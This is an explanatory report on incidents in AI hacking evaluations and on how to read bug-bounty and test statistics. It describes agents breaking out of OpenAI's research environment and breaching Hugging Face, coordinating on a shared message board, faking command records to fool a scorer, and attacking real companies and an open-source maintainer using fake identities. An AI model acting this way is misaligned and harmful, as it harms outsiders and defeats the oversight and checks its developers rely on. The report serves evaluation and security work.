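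The investigators' understanding also changed as OpenAI gave them more data. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and totalled about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators then discovered that they had mistaken the name of an important coordinating agent for that of a project phase. They also estimated how much of the relevant activity on the board their data covered, which they could not have done after the first visit, by trying to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of that activity, but that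 the transcripts captured only a little over 90 per cent of what agents did there because many had gaps.

The investigation had other limits. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems for themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents using that model had joined the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked records of commands to try to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

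OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

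Even within these terms, Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion from OpenAI, whose first statement described agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to generate the secret text, or "flag", that proved success on any task. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had apparently not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed without attacking anyone.

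The difference affects how a developer should fix the test, because hiding the answers better would not have helped agents with impossible tasks, which were a large part of the problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

### The cases at Irregular

Irregular is a security company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models before release. In *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, Semafor (2026) correctly reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The OpenAI case at Irregular was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's internal evaluation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Irregular case on 4 August, along with one at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the institute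 had deliberately turned on internet access.

The tests at Irregular were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but Irregular's environment was online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had also told Claude that it was offline, so the model had reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

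Anthropic described three incidents:

- The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after its written reasoning identified the system as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
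- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

OpenAI's case at Irregular resembles the first of these. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model exploited a basic weakness in the real site. Meta also blamed Irregular's configuration, in a statement to CNN that Willison (2026) quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta, although Meta had not publicly confirmed this, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry.

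Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. The accounts are mostly compatible if Irregular means the scenario with the matching name, which it says affected several customers. Anthropic's other two incidents also took place in or through Irregular's environment, but Irregular's post barely covers them. Irregular does not name its customers, so its post does not establish whether models from any other developer, such as Google, were involved.

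Irregular told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape". Strictly speaking, that is right, because the models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier. The distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but it makes no difference to a company whose database a model has entered.

### What the bounties covered

While agents were finding ways through OpenAI's package server, outsiders were testing other targets. Contestants at Pwn2Own attacked Codex on ordinary computers from 14 to 16 May, starting two days after an agent left the first note on the package server. The GPT-5.5 biology bounty, which covered only jailbreaks in Codex Desktop, closed on 27 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. No participant in either event could have found the server's flaws without going out of scope.

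| What failed | Who ran it | Where it mattered | Could a developer's bounty have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package server with a route to the internet | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | Only a security bounty that included OpenAI's research systems |
| Internet access left on | Irregular | Anthropic's three incidents, Meta's, and OpenAI's separate case | Only a security bounty, and only with Irregular's consent |
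| Fictional target with a real company's name | Irregular | One of Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's separate case | Probably not, because it is not a software flaw |
| Response to early warnings | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | No, because a bounty pays for flaws and does not test how staff react |

The jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI clearly excluded all four. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes closer to covering them, since it accepts reports of agents that take harmful actions. But outsiders can test only the agents OpenAI offers them, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used.

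It is harder to tell whether the companies' bounties for technical security flaws covered evaluation systems. That depended on the lists of eligible systems in force in the first half of 2026, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic quotes in its account of the incidents. The July 2024 copy of OpenAI's rules is too old to show what was eligible then. Irregular's machines were probably out of scope anyway, because a developer cannot normally authorise outsiders to attack another company's systems.

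Putting Artifactory in a bounty's scope might not have been enough to prevent the message board. The agents created the board without exploiting a flaw, using credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory is not designed to hide one user's activity from another. A researcher who reported that two agents could exchange notes this way might have been told that the product was working as intended. Pwn2Own similarly excluded intended functionality. Yet the board let agents share credentials and attack methods, which made the later break-in much easier.

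### Whether an outside test could have found the flaws

The bounties probably missed these problems because they tested other things. The events of July don't contradict Anthropic's results on its classifiers or the Pwn2Own results on Codex, since the evaluations ran without the classifiers that protect customers and the agents were not running on a developer's laptop. Nobody had tested whether the companies could contain their own models, so those results were not evidence that they could.

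OpenAI could have let an outside security team test its private infrastructure before the attack. A public bounty on its research systems would have been risky, since it would have brought strangers close to unreleased models. But companies routinely hire penetration testers to examine private systems, and OpenAI let three outside researchers onto its premises after the attack. A security team could have started with the same container and package access as an agent and tried to reach the internet. Vercel later invited researchers to attempt much the same thing when it included its firewall in its bounty. Researchers could also have looked for flaws in their own copies of Artifactory without any access to OpenAI's network.

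A hired team might still have missed the flaws at OpenAI. The agents had far more time than a few specialists on a two-week contract would have had, and they shared what they learned. OpenAI's responders knew in early July that agents were attacking the server, and they rebuilt it without finding the flaw that agents used two days later. A short test that found nothing would therefore have been weak evidence that the server was secure.

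The problem at Irregular was much easier to find. Anyone who tried to load an ordinary web page from inside the environment would probably have found it within minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped.

Checking the connection would have worked better than reading samples of transcripts, because the connection was open before the model did anything. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at exactly one in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an incident (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095).

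Anthropic first examined 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access, the earliest in April. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a much larger search found another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. The first count was accurate for the runs Anthropic had examined, but too low as a total for its models.

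On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the evaluation continue. Finding a technical flaw would not have corrected that decision, but a covert penetration test could have shown how staff would respond. The test would have been most useful if the testers had imitated an agent, because staff who run hacking evaluations expect to see hacking. Irregular had the same difficulty, since ordinary monitoring tools flag much of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking evaluation.

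### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the research environment. For higher-risk work, it now requires agents' code to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly, to find new weaknesses as the systems change.

OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to warnings. Automated monitors check the agents' written reasoning and actions, and serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it had already studied that case closely when it made the estimate. The rule about pausing may matter more than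 the earlier alarm, because in June staff received a warning and did not act on it.

OpenAI's plan does not include a bounty for its research environment. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings and suggest improvements, but METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess the fixes. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions for tests that suppliers run.

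Irregular disabled the scenario and plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. It also intends to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the test's designers choose a name. It has created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment and promised to publish guidance for the industry.

Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It promised to monitor evaluations continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously, and it chose to plan the fixes as if it were solely responsible. It did not announce a bounty for evaluation environments either, but it began discussing an outside review with METR. Under the proposal, METR would see all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models, whereas at OpenAI it could not run the main model.

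## Tests that switch protections off or ask the model to escape

Testers usually switch off a model's classifiers for cyber evaluations, and Anthropic describes this as standard. If a protected model never produces an attack, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or the classifiers stopped it. A developer needs to know which, because attackers may find a jailbreak and the developer's own researchers may run the model without the classifiers.

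Such results do not describe the protected product that customers use. The instructions also affect what a test measures. When testers tell a model to break out of a sandbox and it does, they learn that it can. If it also attacks someone they never mentioned, they learn something about how it behaves when nobody has asked for an attack.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two cyber ranges, simulated company networks for hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but not what the agents could do on the internet.

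AISI turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents worked inside virtual machines and did not try to break out of them. AISI's general security monitoring covered the systems, but the evaluation itself had no monitoring for agents that went out of bounds.

AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across ten runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

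| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI published the number of runs for Mythos 5 and Sol, and the remaining figures are calculated by subtraction. Comparing runs is better than comparing actions, because AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. For example, creating a fake identity and then using it to pressure someone could count as two actions in a single attack.

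Even the runs were not independent. One agent left messages, accounts and other material on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. Sol's two actions came from a single run, in which it reused an access token that an agent from another developer had left in public. Sol could not have done this if AISI had tested it alone, so its 3 per cent figure partly depends on which other models were in the test.

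AISI had also made a mistake in the instructions for some runs, which led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. This probably encouraged some of them to look elsewhere. But agents also attacked outside targets in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Press headlines left out much of this. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* gives the number of actions, which could be mistaken for the number of attacks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) is accurate but omits the disabled classifiers, which the line below the headline mentions. The law firm Pinsent Masons called the attacks "unprompted" in *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The word is partly right, because nobody had told the agents to deceive or attack real people. But AISI had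 told them to hack a network and given them internet access, and in some runs it had wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed.

AISI later examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. When a long-running agent's full history no longer fits in memory, the agent relies on a summary of its earlier work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

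With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples. Clearer instructions in July would therefore probably have prevented many of the attacks, but better information about who the maintainer was might have made little difference.

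### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then built a test for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software that the target uses. It based the test on the July incident and similar cases at developers. AISI ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, and published the results in September.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model received a difficult hacking exercise, a list of networks it could attack and, in the main version, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. The model had a command line and what looked like accidental internet access. In reality, a second language model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the response to every command, so no attack could reach anyone. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

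A language model wrote 100 scenarios, using guidance on which situations were most likely to bring out the behaviour. The researchers ran each scenario five times, or about 500 runs for a full set, and stopped each run after 200 turns. They sorted the runs by how far the model had gone, from researching an outsider to delivering malicious code. They counted an attempted delivery as the most serious stage even if the simulated maintainer blocked it.

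Astra reached that stage in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Astra's rate is more useful for comparing Astra with Sol, which faced the same kind of scenario. It does not estimate how often Astra would attack strangers in ordinary security work, because the scenarios were designed to bring out attacks.

Help Net Security reported these results under the headline *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The headline omits that the attacks took place in a simulation with the classifiers off, though the article explains both. "Despite being told not to" also does not fit the article's 29.2 per cent figure very well. In those runs, the instructions listed the permitted networks and left out the public internet, but did not explicitly say that everything else was off limits.

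The researchers tested a stricter version by adding the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." They used the ten scenarios that had produced the most bad behaviour from Astra in early testing. Full attacks fell from 52 per cent of runs (26 of 50) to 8 per cent (4 of 49). The headline is accurate for those four runs, but a reader could easily conclude that Astra broke an explicit ban nearly a third of the time.

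The original instructions were still clear enough that the attacks violated them. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes went ahead after concluding in its reasoning that the target was out of scope. In the same ten scenarios, it asked the operator for permission in 82 per cent of runs. The test software always sent an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as approval. A human operator could have refused, so the attack rate might be lower under supervision. But AISI uses the same automatic reply in many of its evaluations, and companies also run agents with no one available to answer.

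OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models the other way round, and the company says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built an evaluation after the Hugging Face attack to test whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond its target. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's result that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

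Both rankings could be correct, because the scenarios differed. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of trap OpenAI tested for but not the supply-chain attacks AISI tested for. A customer who saw only one result would get the wrong idea of how reliably Astra stays in scope.

### When the testers ask for the break-in

Some tests instruct the model to get past a barrier. Anthropic, for example, told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to leave its sandbox. Success in such a test shows that the model is able to escape and followed the instruction, but not that it would try to escape during an unrelated task such as bookkeeping.

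Actions the model wasn't asked to take need to be counted separately from the requested escape. If a model told to leave its sandbox also read a stranger's files, the instruction would explain the escape but not the intrusion. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic sees Mythos as pursuing the user's goal while sometimes treating safety measures as obstacles it can bend. A requested escape can't test that view because escaping is the user's goal, so only the unrequested actions are evidence for or against it.

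AISI's Zero Energy range tests whether a model can break into a company network, rather than out of a sandbox. The model starts on a machine with no login credentials for the network and has to gain administrative control of the part that handles research. Unlike AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI ran the test with internet access turned off and the models' cyber safeguards disabled.

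Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. Sol failed in all of its runs.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* bases its headline on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's headline also doesn't mention that safeguards were disabled, though the article does further down.

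More importantly, an error in the range's network settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Sol presumably had the same advantage, so the error probably does not explain why the newer models did better. But the test measured what the models could do from partway inside the network, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

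The network's machines had automated protection, but it also had no security staff or other response to an intrusion, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports the centre's view that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

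### Planted flaws

Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it more realistic but also makes Sol's failures harder to interpret. Before the Astra models succeeded, AISI could not have been sure there was any way in. Benchmarks with planted flaws avoid this problem.

In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can break out of a container. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), the testers put the container inside a virtual machine and place a flag in the virtual machine's files, outside the container. A model that retrieves the flag has left the container, but the virtual machine still separates it from the testers' own systems. Each model attempts each task five times, and the tasks have difficulty ratings from one to five.

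The flaws are of known types, including configuration mistakes, excessive privileges and kernel weaknesses, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The testers know that every container has a way out, so a model that fails has either missed a flaw or been unable to exploit it. A failed attack on Vercel's sandbox could also mean that the sandbox had no such flaw.

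The success rate depends on the flaws the testers chose. A model that escapes from 60 per cent of deliberately weakened containers might not escape from any properly configured one. A headline saying that AI can break out of its sandbox would omit that the testers had introduced the flaws. The benchmark also reveals little about whether a model can find a new type of flaw, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

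Irregular took the other approach in its FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. Finding such flaws is stronger evidence of danger than escaping a weakened container, but the failures are less informative because nobody can be sure how many of the unsolved challenges had a solution.

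Even when a model solves a task, it may not have exploited the planted flaw, so testers have to check how it got the flag. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### When a result looks too small

Switching off protections tends to make a model look more dangerous than the product, but other conditions, such as limits on time or computing power, have the opposite effect. In SandboxEscapeBench, the first set of models could use 2.5 million tokens, while models added later could use 100 million. If the newer models escape more often, some of the improvement may come from the higher token limit. AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving.

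A test with too few attempts can also miss an ability. A model with a 10 per cent chance of escaping from a container on each attempt would fail five attempts in a row about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Astra also ran out of budget in many of the supply-chain runs while still stuck on creating a fake account, so Souly and colleagues treat 29.2 per cent as a lower bound on what they would have seen in longer runs.

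A model that notices the test can bias the result in either direction. It may attack more freely if it thinks nothing around it is real, because it expects no harm, or hold back if it thinks the testers are checking its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra usually noticed the simulation. In 89 per cent of runs, it described the results of its commands as fabricated, which may have raised its attack rate. Its reasons were sometimes wrong. In one case it cited a string's length of 63 characters as a sign of fakery, but the string actually had 64 characters.

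Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation on eight models and recorded the main reason each model gave when it did not complete a full attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
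| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros at the bottom have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared an attack and mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier or it were more capable. Opus 5.5 never prepared an attack, which looks better, but the newer Anthropic models were also far more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The fall in the attack rate from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for its successors could mean that Anthropic's training improved, that the models got better at recognising tests, or both. Järviniemi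 and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

They still recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 targeted real people while referring to them as "personas" in the exercise.

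## What a count of findings, or the absence of any, can show

Most of these tests produce a small count or zero. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's 2024 bounty, and AISI counted unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Simple statistics can use such figures to estimate a range of plausible success rates or the number of undiscovered flaws. Economists can also treat an unclaimed reward as a clue to what an attack costs. But each method makes assumptions about the people searching, and these rarely hold exactly in a bug bounty.

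### What a zero can rule out

Suppose every try against a system has the same chance of success, p, and no try affects another. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that would produce n straight failures only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 tries, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of tries. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. After one failed try the bound is 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. After five failures it is 45 per cent, and after 100 it is about 3 per cent.

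None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty found a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one try, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.6 per cent. At that rate, the 339 participants in the public demo of February 2025 would have found 5.5 universal jailbreaks on average. They found one, plus a borderline case, so the bounty result did not rule out the demo result, even if Anthropic had used the same system both times.

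Counting by hours leads to the same conclusion. If successes arrive at a steady rate, a period that averages three successes will have none about 5 per cent of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Zero successes in 3,000 hours is therefore consistent with a rate of up to three per 3,000 hours, or 3.7 in the demo's 3,700 hours. The central estimate of 4,720 hours for the 2024 bounty lowers that limit to 2.3, which is still more than the demo produced.

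A more direct check is to assume the same hourly success rate in both tests and calculate how often all the successes would fall in the demo. The demo had 3,700 of the 6,700 hours, so a single success would fall there 55 per cent of the time, and two successes would both fall there 30 per cent of the time. Chance alone could easily produce this pattern. Anthropic had probably loosened the filter between the tests, which may well have helped the attackers, but the counts by themselves are not evidence that it did.

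### Who and what counts as a try

The figure of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one question. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it counted this way because it wanted to know how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, and they spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The rate of universal jailbreaks is therefore one per 339 participants or one per 13,960, depending on who counts as a participant. Anthropic's filter also selects people by their success, which raises the success rate.

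For the 2024 bounty, Anthropic defined an active participant by the number of queries and blocks. Counting all 405 people it invited would have lowered the upper bound from 1.6 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The result would have looked better, although the extra 222 people did little or no work.

Queries are an even worse unit to count. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the 2024 queries against a version of Claude with no safety training, and only about 16 per cent got an answer that passed the grading. The researchers think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. About five in six of the queries would have failed without any defence, so their failure is very weak evidence that the classifiers work. The useful comparison is between success rates on the same queries, which were about 14 per cent with safety training alone,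 2 per cent with an input classifier added and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. More than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest of the ten questions, but only four contained one to the hardest. A universal jailbreak had to answer all ten, so one very hard question could have produced the null result almost by itself. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

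### Why the tries are not independent

The formula assumes that all 183 people had the same chance of succeeding, independently of one another. But people who have read about the same jailbreaks will try the same things and fail together. Their skills also differ greatly. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus score most of the applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and invited people ranging from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters.

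Suppose only ten of the 183 had any realistic chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The other 173 failures would then be irrelevant, and the upper bound on a capable person's chance of success would be 26 per cent. A later test with 20 such people could produce five successes without any change to the system.

The chance of success also rises as people learn. All four successful participants or teams in the demo finished in its last two days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of this would have been less than 1 per cent ((2/7)⁴ ≈ 0.007). The success rate over the first five days would have been a poor forecast for the last two, because participants needed time to work through the levels and improve their attacks.

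### Reading small counts

When a test produces some successes, the result needs a range on both sides. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of tries and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. In AISI's July tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent, and the formula gives a range of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

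That range is not informative, because the runs did not all use one model under the same conditions. Nine of the ten bad runs came from Claude Mythos 5, which had a rate of 21 per cent, with a range of 11 to 35 per cent. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the other models less, the overall figure would have been higher. The true uncertainty is also wider than the calculated range, because later agents used material that earlier ones had left behind.

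AISI's count cannot show that any one of the five models with no bad runs behaves better than Mythos 5, because the five had only 44 runs between them. If AISI divided these about equally, each had about nine, and the upper bound on the rate of bad runs for a model with nine clean runs is 28 per cent.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's successive classifiers. The ranges below give the underlying rates that would fit the number of high-risk vulnerabilities Cunningham and colleagues reported, if testers found them independently at a steady rate.

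| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% range per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 8.9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The production-grade version could be anywhere from slightly worse than the original to 100 times better. If the two were equally weak, testers would have found no more than one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the production-grade version about 15 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three later designs together. They account for well over half of the queries but only eight of the 21 vulnerabilities, and if they were no better than the original, a split that favourable would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. So Anthropic probably improved on the original design, but its figures aren't enough to show that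 the last version was the best.

The absence of universal jailbreaks in the production-grade version is even weaker evidence. Finding none in 198,000 queries is consistent with a rate of up to 15 per million, and the original design's rate was about six per million. Testers sent less than a third as many queries to the newer version, so the drop from four universal jailbreaks to none does not show a clear improvement.

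### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Twenty findings from a bounty could be nearly all the flaws in a system or only a small part of them. Duplicate reports help distinguish these cases. If new reports keep describing known flaws, searchers are running out of flaws they know how to find. If every report describes a different flaw, many more probably remain.

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next valid report will describe a new flaw. The chance is roughly f₁/n, where n is the number of valid reports so far, including duplicates, and f₁ is the number of flaws reported only once. If a bounty has received 40 valid reports of 20 distinct flaws, eight of them reported only once, the chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw is about 8/40, or 20 per cent.

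*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to automated software testing, which it compares to an ecologist's search for species in a rainforest. An ecologist who catches many insects of a few common species and single specimens of several rare ones can infer that other rare species remain undiscovered. A fuzzer similarly discovers new program behaviour as it tries more inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the Good-Turing estimate for this purpose because it works for any mixture of common and rare species.

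The estimate can also make a test that finds no flaws informative, provided the tester records other kinds of discovery. Say a fuzzer tries 10 million inputs without a crash, and 50 of the paths it takes through the program appear only once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in 10 million, or five in a million. If the tester counts a crash as a new kind of behaviour, the chance that the next input causes the first crash can't be much higher than that. Böhme calls the chance of a first crash the residual risk. Earlier researchers had argued that a fuzzer that finds nothing gives no confidence, even after running for a year.

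To check the method, Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer called AFL on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program's code, which violates the method's assumption of random sampling. The estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

A bug bounty is much further from random sampling than fuzzing is. It may produce 40 reports, whereas a fuzzer tries millions of inputs, and researchers choose targets according to their skills and the rewards. In jailbreak tests, a chatbot's answers also have no obvious equivalent of a program's paths. A tester could sort attacks into techniques, but the estimate would then depend on how narrowly they defined each technique.

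### What overlapping searches can show

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next report is new, but not how many flaws remain. For that, ecologists use capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. For two teams that search the same system separately, the estimated total is:

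N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number both found. If one team finds 12, another finds 10 and they share six, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain.

The method assumes that a flaw the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. It usually is easier, because searchers tend to have the same training, tools and habits. Suppose a system has 40 flaws, ten easy and 30 hard, and two teams each find 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 12 flaws and they share 8.4, so the formula estimates a total of about 17. The teams would conclude that only one or two flaws were left when there were about 24.

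Unreported duplicates cause the opposite error. A researcher gains nothing by reporting a flaw somebody else has already reported, and Vercel told researchers in advance which types of flaw it would treat as duplicates. If researchers therefore don't report flaws they believe are known, their reports overlap less than their findings do, and the estimate comes out too high. Nobody can say in general which error is larger, so an estimate from a bounty is best treated as a rough indication.

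The calculation is more reliable when the teams use different methods. Anthropic had a chance to try this when expert testers outside its bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifiers. The bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries, so the two groups had no universal jailbreak in common. The formula therefore gives no finite estimate, and the data don't put an upper limit on how many others exist.

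### Why more searching brings less

Testing becomes less productive as it goes on, because searchers find the common flaws first. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a paper on bug bounties by Maillart and colleagues, cites a 1989 result that the testing time needed is inversely proportional to the acceptable failure rate, so halving the failure rate requires doubling the total testing time. Going from one failure per 1,000 hours to one per 2,000 might take another 1,000 hours of testing, and the next halving would take 2,000 more.

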